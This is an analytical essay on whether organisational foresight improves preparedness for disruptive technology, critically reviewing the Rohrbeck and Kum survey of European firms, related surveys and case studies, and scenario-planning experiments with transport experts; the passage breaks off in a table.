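# Does organisational foresight improve preparedness for disruptive technology? The evidence from companies, governments and AI laboratories

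## What organisational foresight is and what would show that it works

Organisational foresight is organised, repeated work in which a company, ministry or other body explores possible futures to inform its current decisions. In companies, people usually call it corporate foresight. *Corporate foresight*, a research review by Marinković, Al-Tabbaa and colleagues (2022), traces the practice to the 1950s, both to Gaston Berger's "prospective" school of planning in France and to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The oil company Shell brought scenarios into business planning in the 1970s. Many governments now have permanent foresight units. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, states the ambition that all civil servants should routinely consider future change when they give advice and propose investments. AI developers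 have also adopted parts of the practice.

Organisations pay for foresight because they hope to be readier when a new technology upsets their plans. It is hard to establish whether foresight makes them readier. Much of the difficulty goes away if we ask what the organisation decided differently because of the foresight, and what evidence shows it.

### The terms, and a pump maker to illustrate them

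A hypothetical firm will help define the other terms. It makes diesel pumps for irrigating farmland and earns about £10 million in an ordinary year. Solar-powered pumps have begun to appear in the trade press. They are expensive and rather weak, but they need no fuel.

A disruptive technology is one that makes an organisation's existing products, skills or rules inadequate. Solar pumps would disrupt a maker of diesel pumps if farmers switched to them and the firm no longer needed its engine mechanics' skills. The US National Academies use the term for a technology that brings sudden change to established technologies or markets, and give digital photography as an example. Some business scholars use it only when a cheap and at first inferior product improves until it takes the leading firms' customers. The broad sense suits ministries better, because they have no customers to lose but their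 rules can become inadequate. For example, limits on groundwater use that worked while fuel bills discouraged pumping may fail once pumping costs next to nothing.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. The Government Office for Science calls these signs weak signals, which begin as background noise and may turn out to be part of a significant pattern. At the pump maker, one engineer does the scanning, spending her Fridays on patents, tender notices and the price of solar panels.

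A scenario is a detailed description of one way the future could go, and planners normally use several together. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that most of them agree, despite decades of complaints from scholars that the word has no agreed meaning. By most definitions, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A common method is to choose two uncertainties and write a scenario for each combination of outcomes. If the pump maker chooses the price of panels (falls or holds) and the government's diesel subsidy (stays or goes), it has four scenarios to write.

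A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials or managers talk through their response to an invented crisis. The pump maker's directors might imagine that their largest distributor has cancelled next year's diesel order, and discuss who would call the bank and who has the authority to stop the engine line. Preparedness means having the plans, resources and authority in place to respond when a change arrives. The firm is prepared for a shift to solar pumps if it has a tested design, money set aside to build it, and a manager who can switch the line over without waiting for a board meeting.

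Some definitions of foresight include success as a requirement. Marinković and colleagues adopt one from a 2015 paper by Rohrbeck and others, which includes "triggering appropriate organizational responses" and creating value by reaching critical resources ahead of competitors. Under that definition, a scenario team whose work nobody used was not doing foresight, so foresight cannot fail. Testing whether foresight works requires a definition that leaves the result open, such as one that requires only the aim of informing decisions.

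### Five steps from noticing to benefiting

Suppose the pump maker's engineer notices that solar panel prices have halved in three years. She and her colleagues interpret this to mean that, at that pace, solar pumps will undercut diesel well before the firm has paid off the engine foundry it plans to build. The board decides to drop the foundry. It then commits £2 million and six engineers to a solar design. When farmers switch to solar, the firm does better than it would have otherwise.

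*Futures & Foresight*, the OECD's guidance for governments, divides the work into perceiving, making sense and acting, and describes the three as a constant loop. This is a fair account of how practitioners spend their time. For judging evidence, it helps to split "acting" into deciding and committing resources, because boards pass resolutions that nobody funds. It also helps to assess the outcome separately from both, because a well-funded decision can still be wrong.

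Evidence that one step succeeds, such as a study showing excellent scanning, does not show that the other four do. Suppose each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the one before it did. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so a firm can be good at every step and still benefit only about one time in three.

Organisations fail at different points in the chain. UNPOG's *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026), a brief from a United Nations office on governance, reports that most foresight units remain isolated from the core of government decision-making, so what they notice and interpret tends not to influence decisions. The OECD calls this the "impact gap" and attributes it partly to weak support from senior decision makers and a general aversion to uncertainty. Wack, who had run scenario work at Shell, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that people usually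 responded to a technically sound first set with "So what! What do I do with scenarios?" In his experience, such scenarios improved understanding but gave managers nothing to act on.

Further along the chain, Wade and others studied the public reports of 24 major Australian companies that describe climate scenarios. As Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise the result, only a subset of the companies showed concrete shifts in investment, business model or risk management. (Public reports may omit decisions that a company would rather not advertise. They may also make scenario work look more consequential than it was.)

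Foresight sometimes has a delayed and indirect effect. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where leaders in 2006 rejected scenarios built around commercial and international partners in spaceflight. The idea of the centre as an "integrator" of such partners spread anyway, and alliances with industry and a new post of chief technologist followed. An evaluator would have recorded a failure in 2007, but one working much later might give the scenarios too much credit, since commercial spaceflight was growing anyway and the study's lead researcher had spent more than three decades inside NASA.

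### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A forecast states how likely a particular outcome is, so it can be scored once the outcome is known. Suppose the pump maker's engineer gives a 70 per cent chance that solar pumps will have a fifth of the market by 2030. A standard scoring method counts the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and her probability. Her score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if solar pumps reach that share, and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, if they don't. A lower average score over many questions indicates a better forecaster. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus run tournaments on this principle, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) applies the same kind of test to AI models. A set of scenarios normally carries no probabilities, so it can't be scored this way.

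Scenario planners deliberately leave out probabilities. Wack argued that forecasts rest on the assumption that tomorrow will look much like today. They are often right, so people come to trust them, but they fail just before a major shift, when managers most need them. Forecasting is also difficult over long horizons. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, told an Edge (2015) master class that on questions five years ahead hardly anyone had done appreciably better than chance, and those who did had not beaten simple extrapolation. Foresight typically looks further ahead than five years, according to BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for professional evaluators.

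Foresight and forecasting can overlap. BetterEvaluation lists forecasting among the activities of foresight, and Tetlock has argued for combining the two. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) reports that several commentators doubted the combination could work under deep uncertainty, where it may be impossible to assign credible probabilities. A modest version still seems feasible. The pump maker could assign no probabilities to its four scenarios and still make scored forecasts about their early signs, such as the price of panels next December.

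A scenario is not a prediction, so it may be worth writing even if it never happens. The planners wouldn't assign a probability to the scenario in which the diesel subsidy ends overnight, but suppose it is one in ten. The firm can spend £200,000 redesigning its pump housing to take either an engine or an electric motor, which would save £3 million in that scenario. The expected saving is £300,000, so the redesign is worth the cost. Nine times in ten, though, the subsidy survives and the accounts show only the £200,000 spent.

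A scenario that never happens can be useful in other ways. Wack thought it essential to include a "surprise-free" scenario, even though in his experience it rarely came true, because managers who recognised their own outlook in one scenario were less likely to reject the others. A scenario can also prompt action that prevents it, as when a ministry foresees an empty aquifer and keeps it full by tightening its pumping rules.

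Foresight is hard to test because accuracy is the wrong measure and a single result is weak evidence. The same reasoning can also excuse any outcome, since a team can claim that it foresaw the scenario if it comes true and that the exercise broadened people's minds if it doesn't. A better test is whether the exercise changed the decision. Each director could write down before the workshop what they would do about the foundry, and somebody could compare those notes with what the board later approves and funds.

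### How the evidence can mislead

Suppose the pump maker sets up a scenario team and its profit rises from £10 million to £12 million in three years. The team's effect is the difference between the £12 million and what the firm would have earned without the team, which evaluators call the counterfactual. If a similar rival with no scenario team went from £10 million to £11.8 million over the same period because a drought raised demand for pumps, the best estimate of the team's effect falls from £2 million to £200,000, before subtracting salaries. Where many causes are at work, BetterEvaluation advises evaluators to look for foresight's contribution instead of trying to prove causation. It recommends contribution analysis, a step-by-step way of building the causal argument without an experiment. That advice is sensible as far as it goes, but a contribution is still a causal claim, because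 it implies that something was different as a result of the foresight.

Reverse causality is the possibility that success leads to foresight rather than the other way round. Suppose that, of 100 firms, 50 are thriving and 50 are struggling, for reasons unrelated to foresight. Thriving firms can more easily afford scenario teams, so 30 of them have one, compared with 10 of the struggling firms. A researcher surveying these firms would find that 75 per cent of those with teams are thriving (30 of 40), against 33 per cent of those without (20 of 60), even though the teams had no effect. Measuring foresight first and profit some years later helps only partly, because profitable firms tend to stay profitable.

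Suppose 60 of 100 pump makers had run scenario workshops and 40 had not, and the arrival of solar pumps put half of each group out of business. A researcher who visits the 50 survivors will find that 30 of them, or 60 per cent, had used scenarios, and may conclude that scenarios helped them survive. But the researcher will miss the 30 firms that used scenarios and failed.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, is easier to miss. Suppose the pump maker earns either £14 million or £6 million a year, depending only on a coin toss. If the board hires a foresight consultant after a £6 million year, the next year's profit will average £10 million whatever the consultant does, and the consultant will appear to have added £4 million. Governments run the same risk when they set up foresight units just after a crisis, since the following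 years would probably have been calmer anyway.

Organisers often evaluate foresight by asking participants whether it was useful, but the answers are weak evidence that it works. Suppose 50 people attend a pump maker's foresight workshop, 30 return the feedback form and 24 tick "useful". The organisers can report 80 per cent satisfaction, although only 48 per cent of those who attended called the workshop useful. Some of the 24 probably commissioned it, and none has yet changed a decision because of it, such as by cancelling a planned foundry.

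### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the research consists of case studies. Marinković and colleagues found 73 empirical articles on corporate foresight in business and management journals from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 48 were qualitative, including 45 case studies. Another 15 used mixed methods, and only 10 were purely quantitative, eight of them surveys. Most of the articles dealt with large multinationals, which are almost by definition companies that have survived.

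A case history can show directly whether foresight changed a decision, provided that there are dated documents, such as board minutes from before and after the exercise, or records of a budget being moved or a project stopped. Interviews given after a success are much weaker evidence, because people tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it. Even a well-documented case doesn't show how many other firms did the same and failed.

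Surveys cover many organisations and can show whether foresight and success are correlated. The best ones also measure foresight before success. In *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) linked the "future preparedness" of 83 European firms to their later results. Their measure of preparedness was whether a firm's foresight practice matched what its environment required. Surveys seldom record particular decisions, so they tend to link the first step to the fifth without evidence about the steps in between.

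Experiments have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Randomly assigning people to work with or without scenarios supplies the missing counterfactual, and with enough people it also deals with reverse causality and regression to the mean. But nobody can randomly assign companies to a decade of foresight, so experimenters mostly measure judgements, which belong to the second and third steps. In *Why corporate foresight matters according to research*, Fergnani and Woeffray concede that surprisingly little work has tested the benefits empirically, then list five. Four concern how people think and behave, namely their decision-making style, flexibility, appetite for risk and sense of control. Only one, from Rohrbeck and Kum, concerns company results, which is a thin basis for Fergnani and Woeffray's conclusion that evidence of a benefit to the bottom line is "mounting".

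Programme evaluations study a single programme using documents and interviews, ideally with measurements taken before it began. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators of government foresight have mainly asked whether a programme was run efficiently, and more recently whether it influenced decisions. An evaluator who reports two years into a programme that looks fifteen years ahead can document decisions and budgets, but the outcome that would justify them is more than a decade away.

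## The study of 83 European firms and other company surveys

The best-known evidence that foresight improves financial results comes from Rohrbeck and Kum, who surveyed the foresight practices of large European firms in 2008 and looked up the same firms' financial results for 2015. Business schools and consultants have repeated their findings that well-prepared firms were 33 per cent more profitable than average and that their market value grew 200 per cent more. Measuring foresight seven years before the results is an improvement on most other surveys, which ask managers about foresight and success in the same questionnaire. But the strength of the evidence depends on how the study sorted its firms and how many were left by the end.

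### How the study sorted firms

Rohrbeck and Kum argue that some firms need more foresight than others, just as reflexes matter more in table tennis than in chess. They therefore assess future preparedness by comparing a firm's foresight with how much it needs.

They invited 467 multinationals with annual revenue above €100 million, and 135 replied. They discarded 52 replies as incomplete or inconsistent, which left 83 firms. For 2015 they could find profit figures for 70 of these. Only 42 of the 70 were listed on a stock exchange and so had a market value to track. The profit results therefore rest on 15 per cent of the firms invited, and the market value results on 9 per cent. (They also spread the questionnaire through social networks and partner organisations, so nobody knows how many firms saw it and ignored it.)

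At each firm, a manager in innovation, market research, foresight or product development answered 45 questions. Thirty-five were about how mature the firm's foresight was, and these fell into three groups. "Perceiving" means looking for signs of change, "prospecting" means working out what they imply, and "probing" means trying out a response, for example with a prototype or a new venture. The other ten were about how much the firm needed foresight, which depends on how complex and volatile its environment is.

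If the pump maker had been large enough to take part, its manager would have answered on a scale from 1 to 5. An average below 2 would put the firm at level 1, from 2 to just under 3 at level 2, from 3 to just under 4 at level 3, and 4 or more at level 4.

| Scale | Questions | Total of answers | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 14 | 57 | 4.07 | 4 |
| Prospecting | 9 | 29 | 3.22 | 3 |
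| Probing | 12 | 35 | 2.92 | 2 |
| Complexity | 4 | 10 | 2.50 | 2 |
| Volatility | 6 | 20 | 3.33 | 3 |

A firm's maturity is the lowest of its three practice levels, because Rohrbeck and Kum assume that foresight is only as strong as its weakest practice. The pump maker's maturity is therefore 2. A firm's need is the higher of its two environment levels, because they think either complexity or volatility is enough to make foresight necessary. The pump maker's need is therefore 3. Its maturity is one level below its need, which makes it "vulnerable". A firm two or more levels below its need is "in danger", one whose maturity equals its need is "vigilant", and one whose maturity exceeds its need is "neurotic".

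The pump maker is only narrowly classed as vulnerable. If its manager had given one more point on one of the twelve probing questions, the total would have been 36 and the average exactly 3, which would have made the firm vigilant. It would also have been vigilant if the rule averaged the three practice levels instead of taking the lowest.

A firm can count as "vigilant" while doing little foresight, because level 1 practices are enough in a level 1 environment. In 2008, 36 per cent of the sample (about 30 firms) was vigilant, but only 29 per cent (about 24 firms) had a maturity of 3 or 4, so at least six vigilant firms had practices in the bottom half of the scale. The study can't show whether firms that do foresight outperform firms that don't.

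The questionnaire also doesn't cover whether foresight ever led the firm to stop, start or fund anything. Its probing questions cover whether foresight is linked to research and development (R&D), marketing or strategic management, whether top managers commission it, and whether the firm rewards staff for scanning.

### What the tests found

Rohrbeck and Kum compared each firm with others in its industry. They called the most profitable fifth outperformers and the least profitable fifth underperformers, then pooled the industries. In 2015, vigilant firms made up 63 per cent of the outperformers and 24 per cent of the underperformers. No neurotic or in-danger firm was an outperformer. Ranking the firms by growth in market value produced similar results.

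They then repeated the comparison with profits from 2008, the year of the questionnaire, and this time the outperformers were on average less well prepared than the underperformers.

In a third test, they tracked how firms' ranks changed between 2008 and 2015. Of the vigilant firms, 40 per cent rose, 55 per cent kept their rank and 5 per cent fell. Only 9 per cent of the other firms rose.

Rohrbeck and Kum also used interviews, public sources and research reports to look for signs of how foresight might have helped. They describe ten vigilant firms that finished as outperformers and five poorly prepared ones that finished as underperformers. One healthcare company with a global foresight unit went from the bottom group to the top after launching malaria-detection apps and telemedicine in emerging countries. A chemicals supplier that took 40 per cent of its revenue from graphite electrodes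 failed to foresee that they would become a commodity, and lost much of its market share. These cases are the closest the study comes to showing what a firm decided differently. But Rohrbeck and Kum picked only firms that fitted the predicted pattern, and their summaries describe a foresight practice and a product launch without showing that one led to the other. They acknowledge that this part of the study cannot establish causation.

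Their last test compared average results. Rohrbeck's 2018 lecture slides, *Corporate foresight – why, how and what's next*, show the figures for all four groups together.

| Group in 2008 | Average profitability, 2015 | Average growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | 10% | −6% |
| All firms | 12% | 25% |

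The well-known "33 per cent" is the four-point gap between 16 and 12 per cent, divided by 12. The "200 per cent" is the 50-point gap between growth of 75 and 25 per cent, divided by 25. Both calculations are correct, but the second makes the difference sound larger than it is. An average firm worth €100 million in 2008 would have been worth €125 million in 2015, and a vigilant one €175 million, or 40 per cent more. That is annual growth of about 3.2 per cent for the average firm and 8.3 per cent for the vigilant one.

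In the table, firms' results don't improve steadily with more foresight. Vulnerable firms had less foresight than they needed but still gained more market value than the average firm. Neurotic firms, which had more than they needed, did worst on that measure. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such firms may lack persistence or fail to carry out new plans.

Most of this detail disappeared as the figures spread. Aarhus BSS's *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, a 2018 announcement from the business school where Rohrbeck then taught, made the causal claim in its title. When Rohrbeck (2019) presented the study again for his next school, EDHEC, in *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, he said that the results also applied to Danish companies of all sizes, although the study had excluded firms with revenue below €100 million. Foresight Factory, which sells trend research,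 says on its website that "foresight-led brands" are 33 per cent more profitable, but under the study's definitions such a brand may well be "neurotic", meaning that it does more foresight than it needs.

### Luck, recovery and other explanations

Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15 per cent as significant, on the grounds that other descriptive studies do the same, and did not use a standard statistical test. That threshold is far too low for groups this small. The ten vigilant outperformers they describe would be 63 per cent of a group of 16. Suppose the top and bottom groups had 16 firms each and preparedness made no difference, so that each firm had a 36 per cent chance of being vigilant. The groups would still differ by more than 15 percentage points about one time in three.

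The main results are stronger than the study's own test required. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 63 against 24 per cent only about one time in 25. It would produce the gap between 40 and 9 per cent in the share of firms that rose less than one time in a hundred, if the comparison included all 50 of the other firms with profit data. But these odds hold only if the scoring rules were fixed before anyone could see the results. Rohrbeck and Kum don't say when they settled the rules. They presented future preparedness as a new measure in a paper they submitted in 2017, when the 2015 accounts already existed. A different rule can move a firm from one group to another, as the pump maker shows.

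The market value figure looks weaker. If vigilant firms had been 36 per cent of the 42 listed firms, their growth alone would have added 27 points to the overall average, which was reported as 25 per cent and also includes the growth of the vulnerable firms. So there were probably fewer vigilant firms, perhaps ten. If one of ten had grown by 500 per cent, the other nine would need to have grown by only 28 per cent each for the group to average 75 per cent. The study reports averages and not medians, so we can't check whether one firm raised the average this way.

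The better-prepared firms were doing worse in 2008, which Rohrbeck and Kum see as support for their conclusion. They argue that if good management produced both strong foresight and strong profits, the two should have gone together in 2008 as well. Since they didn't, the later success looks like a delayed effect of preparation. They suggest that thriving firms had seen no reason to prepare. This is a good argument against the simplest kind of reverse causality, in which firms buy foresight because they are rich.

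Regression to the mean would also fit the pattern. Firms that were having an unusually bad year in 2008 would tend to do better later whatever they did about foresight, and firms already at the top could not rise any further. Rohrbeck and Kum do not discuss this possibility, which is an inference from their figures and not a finding of any study.

A made-up example illustrates how much this could explain. Of 70 firms in 2008, 14 are in the bottom rank, 42 in the middle and 14 at the top. Twenty of the 70 are vigilant and, like the better-prepared firms of 2008, start lower than the rest, with eight at the bottom, ten in the middle and two at the top. If the ranks were reshuffled at random by 2015, a bottom firm would have an 80 per cent chance of rising and a middle firm a 20 per cent chance. On average, 42 per cent of the vigilant firms would rise, against 22 per cent of the others.

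So chance alone could produce the 40 per cent that Rohrbeck and Kum report for vigilant firms, but not the 9 per cent they report for the rest. After a complete reshuffle, vigilant firms would also make up about 29 per cent of the outperformers, the same as their share of all firms, rather than 63 per cent. Regression to the mean can probably explain part of the climb, but it can't explain why vigilant firms ended up ahead. It is a bigger problem for market value, because growth was measured from the year of the financial crash, and a share price that had halved would grow by 100 per cent just by recovering.

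The struggling firms may have recovered for reasons other than foresight. To explain the 2008 result, Rohrbeck and Kum cite research by Chen, who found that firms spend more on R&D when they expect disappointing returns. If the better-prepared firms were also spending more on R&D, new products could explain their later profits, with or without a foresight team. A new chief executive brought in to rescue a firm might also have set up a foresight unit in the same year as cutting costs and selling the weakest division, and those other changes could have raised profits. The study adjusts for industry by ranking firms against their direct rivals, but it does not adjust for R&D spending, past performance, investment or ownership, which Rohrbeck and Kum list as factors to examine in a larger sample.

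About ten vigilant firms are also missing from the test of changes in rank. The paper reports that one vigilant firm, or 5 per cent, fell in rank, which implies that the test included about 20, down from about 30 in 2008. Only 13 of the 83 firms lacked profit data for 2015, so either vigilant firms disappeared far more often than others or the test used fewer than 70 firms. The paper does not explain the difference. If the ten missing firms had been included and none had risen, the share of vigilant firms that rose would drop from 40 to 27 per cent. The omissions could also understate the advantage of vigilant firms, if the missing firms include badly prepared ones that went bankrupt.

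Each firm's score depended on one manager's answers, and many of the managers were rating their own work or that of close colleagues. Careless answers would usually weaken a real effect rather than create a false one, and managers had some reason to be candid because they were promised a tailored comparison with other firms. The timing of the survey is more troubling. Rohrbeck and Kum collected the answers over four months in the autumn of 2008, and three of the six volatility questions were about how strongly the firm was affected by financial markets, by the world economy and by major changes in the past three years. A firm hit by the crash might have reported a greater need for foresight than it would have a year earlier, and so been classed as vulnerable instead of vigilant even though its foresight had not changed.

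A firm's perceived need for foresight may depend on how good its foresight already is. In 2020 the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, a German research organisation, interviewed 400 executives of large American and European companies. Buder reports in *The Value of Foresight in a VUCA world* that executives at companies with the best foresight described their markets as less complex and more predictable. (VUCA stands for volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous.) Buder counts this as a benefit of foresight. On Rohrbeck and Kum's scale, however, such answers would lower a firm's measured need for foresight, so a firm that was very good at foresight could be classed as neurotic because it found its market easier to understand and predict.

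Rohrbeck and Kum concede that the small sample is an important limitation, but they argue that five different tests support the same conclusion and that rank within an industry is hard to distort. The tests do agree, but they mostly use the same firms, questionnaire and two years of accounts, so a flaw in any of these would affect nearly all of them. The results suggest that firms whose foresight matched their need in 2008 were more profitable than their rivals in 2015, by a margin that is probably not just luck. The results don't show whether foresight was the reason, so the paper's claim of "strong evidence for the positive impact" of foresight is overstated.

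### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent team appears to have repeated the study. Rohrbeck has run two more large surveys, but the results he has presented cover companies' preparedness, not their later performance. His 2018 slides report that 25 per cent of 200 companies were vigilant. In preliminary results from *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (Rohrbeck, 2024), fewer than one in five of the 209 companies surveyed in 2023 were prepared. These figures do not show that preparedness has fallen from 36 per cent in 2008, because the measure has changed each time. The 2018 version added the hostility of the environment and the firm's strategic ambition to the assessment of a firm's need for foresight. The 2023 version rates six capabilities on five levels and drops the "in danger" group. The 2024 slides still list among their key messages that prepared organisations are more successful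 financially.

This result could now be checked by matching the 200 companies in the 2018 survey with their accounts for 2025. That would give the same seven-year gap as the study of 83 firms, with more than twice as many companies and a measure fixed in advance. It would help if someone other than Rohrbeck did the matching, since his 2018 slides report more than 30 projects helping companies to set up foresight.

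Other surveys compare foresight with performance at a single point in time. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital, but they could not rule out that stronger companies were more likely to use scenarios. In *The value contribution of strategic foresight*, Rohrbeck and Schwarz (2013) asked 77 large multinationals what they gained from foresight, and concluded that it can help firms notice, interpret and respond to change, influence others and learn. According to a summary by the foresight website Future Screening (2013), 42 per cent of the top-performing firms fully agreed that foresight reduced uncertainty, revealed opportunities and threats, and prompted discussion of strategy, compared with 21 to 23 per cent of medium performers and 6 to 25 per cent of low performers.

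That pattern seems to conflict with Rohrbeck and Kum's finding that the best performers of 2008 were the less prepared firms, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. Managers at a successful company may speak well of its foresight, as they might of its training, even if its practices fall short of what its market requires. If so, surveys in which managers rate the value of foresight will tend to link it with success.

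In interviews in April and May 2020, Buder found that 56 per cent of executives at companies with poor foresight said Covid-19 was having a high impact on their operations, compared with 17 per cent at companies with the best foresight. These percentages make no allowance for industry, although the pandemic hit airlines much harder than software companies for reasons that had little to do with planning. The sample was also not representative, and the same executives both rated their company's foresight and reported the damage. Still, this is one of the few surveys in the field that concern a real shock.

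More recent surveys of large companies are better evidence of how firms use foresight than of whether it works. Schwarz and Kleine, in *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight*, describe a 2025 study of 400 senior executives at companies on the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. Of these companies, 81 per cent used foresight for setting goals but only 43 per cent for long-term strategic planning, and 42 per cent had a foresight unit with its own staff and budget. Almost all the executives thought foresight highly effective for understanding customers' needs (98 per cent) and for finding new customers (99 per cent). Because the ratings are nearly uniform, they can't be used to distinguish the firms that gained something from foresight from those that didn't. For comparison, *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational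 agility* reports a quasi-experiment in which scenario planning made no significant difference to how agile participants thought their organisation was.

Backler and Iny, of the Boston Consulting Group's research institute, surveyed executives at 500 organisations and report that moving from standard to more advanced foresight "is associated with a 5% increase in financial performance". The figure comes from a consultancy, and the executives reported both the foresight and the performance themselves. It is much lower than 33 per cent, though the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

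### Innovation and changed decisions

If foresight raises profits, it presumably does so by changing what a firm makes, sells or buys. The performance surveys don't cover this step, but research on innovation does. That research is disappointing, given that companies have been buying radars and scenario workshops for at least a decade. In *The Impact of Strategic Foresight on Innovation*, Linares-Barbero and De La Vega (2025) reviewed 46 journal articles published between 2011 and 2024. They found that researchers were trying to show a favourable effect on innovation, but that the empirical work was limited and mostly qualitative. They also describe the research as inconsistent, with little understanding of how foresight leads to innovation.

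Marinković and colleagues reached a similar view of the wider field, which they call fragmented. Their review also shows how later papers can overstate a result. They cite Rohrbeck and Kum to support the idea that foresight gives firms the flexibility and responsiveness to counter disruption, but Rohrbeck and Kum measured profits and market value, not flexibility or responsiveness.

Jissink, Schweitzer and Rohrbeck compared individual projects instead of whole companies in one of the few quantitative studies of innovation. According to Rohrbeck's 2018 slides, projects whose teams searched further ahead were more innovative, and the link was stronger where there was spare money. Intensive planning weakened the link, but very little planning was also harmful. Studying projects is promising because a company runs many of them, so a researcher can compare those that used foresight with those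 that didn't under the same chief executive. But companies may also give the adventurous projects to teams with spare money and an open brief.

The richest account of how foresight changed decisions is Rohrbeck and Gemünden's *Corporate Foresight: Its Three Roles in Enhancing the Innovation Capacity of a Firm* (2011), which draws on 107 interviews and internal documents from 19 companies, most of them European. Foresight teams tend to overstate their own influence, so Rohrbeck and Gemünden also interviewed 42 "internal customers", the managers who were supposed to use the results.

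Their most concrete example is Volkswagen. Its American sales were falling, so it moved 23 managers from different departments to Los Angeles for 18 months. They interviewed community leaders and stayed for two or three days at a time with the families of leading customers. They found that most of Volkswagen's American models lay outside the parts of the market with the highest demand, and the company introduced three new models there. A similar project in China led to four more. The example shows the steps from noticing to deciding to spending, but not whether the new cars sold better than the ones Volkswagen would otherwise have launched. A company that acts when sales are falling may also see some recovery anyway.

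Elsewhere in the study, an interviewee said that foresight had led the company to move to smaller, four-cylinder engines when everyone thought the idea was crazy. Deutsche Bank's research unit wrote scenarios for the German economy. In the one it judged most likely, networks of firms created 15 per cent of all value, compared with 3 per cent at the time. The bank then set an aim of working with other firms more often. That is a much weaker change than a new engine, because a company can set an aim without spending any money on it.

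Rohrbeck's 2018 slides add the case of General Electric. In 2004 the company identified water scarcity as a major trend and decided that a water business would fit well with its energy business. In 2005 it built a pilot plant and bought Ionics, a water treatment company, and in 2006 it bought another, Zenon. The sequence from identifying the trend to buying the companies is clear. The slides also report that energy and water brought in 31 per cent of General Electric's earnings in 2013, but this proves much less, because the company had a very large energy business long before it took an interest in water.

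Nineteen of the 42 internal customers interviewed worked at Deutsche Telekom, and the researchers interviewed none at three of the companies. Rohrbeck had worked on foresight at Deutsche Telekom and on innovation at Volkswagen, which no doubt helped him get access but also makes him less of an outsider. The sample consists of companies with foresight activities, so it offers no comparison with companies that made equally bold decisions without them.

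From their interviews, Rohrbeck and Gemünden identify three roles for a foresight team. As initiator, it starts new projects by spotting customers' needs, technologies and rivals' products. As strategist, it helps steer the company towards new fields. As opponent, it challenges existing projects and looks for disruptions that could make them worthless. One company had six full-time staff in the opponent role, who attended project presentations and milestone meetings and confronted the engineers with what they had seen elsewhere. Managers rated the practice a success.

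The opponent role matters most when a technology threatens the existing business, but it came up least in the interviews. Of the 531 interview passages that Rohrbeck and Gemünden assigned to one of the roles, 263 concerned the initiator, 217 the strategist and only 51 the opponent. Passage counts are a crude measure of what companies do, since they also depend on what the interviewers asked about most. Still, the counts suggest that these companies used foresight mainly to find new things to sell, and much less often to question what they were already building.

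## Experiments on how scenarios change expert judgement

Before a company or ministry can drop a project it is already building, the people responsible have to change their minds about it. Experiments can test whether scenarios help people do this by asking participants about the same investment before and after a scenario exercise. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on the question, all with students. They ran three more studies, with experts who were advising on real transport projects.

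### The freight workshops

The studies were part of Future Freight Flows, a project to help American transport agencies decide what to build over the next 30 years. One workshop was at a state transport department, which wanted advice on 16 possible investments in infrastructure such as roads and railways. A second, at an ocean port, covered 15 investments. The third, at a federal transport agency, covered 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The organisers picked participants for their knowledge of the region, typically owners of haulage firms, transport executives from large companies and government planners. The participants knew that the agency would use their views in its planning.

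Each expert answered the same questionnaire three times, first online a few days before the workshop. At the state department and the port, the questionnaire asked whether the agency should make each investment and how confident the expert was in that advice. After the first round, the researchers emailed each expert one of three or four scenarios. They assigned the scenarios at random, while making sure that each went to a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners.

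On the day, the experts with the same scenario met as a group, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need if it came true. Each expert then used poker chips on a shared sheet to divide 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario, and to veto one to three as wasteful. They could move the chips after hearing one another's reasons. Then they filled in the questionnaire again, individually and anonymously.

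In the afternoon the groups came together. They watched the videos for all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted, and looked for investments that would be useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. They then answered the questionnaire a third time.

### What the experts changed

Between the first and third questionnaires, the experts at the state department changed 189 of 343 judgements, or 55 per cent. At the port they changed 198 of 285, or about 70 per cent. A change could be a new recommendation, a new level of confidence or both. Some of the difference between the two workshops is probably due to the questionnaires, since the port's had seven levels of confidence and the state's only four, so the port's could record smaller changes.

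Average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. Some experts became more confident and others less, and these changes roughly cancelled out. This casts some doubt on the advice of the many advocates who recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence.

The advice itself shifted a little. At the state department, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell from 80 to 73 per cent, a change that Phadnis and colleagues report in a table but do not discuss.

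The second questionnaire isolates the effect of working with one scenario. Phadnis and colleagues classed an investment as useful in a scenario if its share of the group's points was at least proportional and at least three times its share of the vetoes. They reversed the rule to define wasteful investments. At the port, the experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after working with a single scenario, in the following directions.

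| The group's verdict on the investment | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
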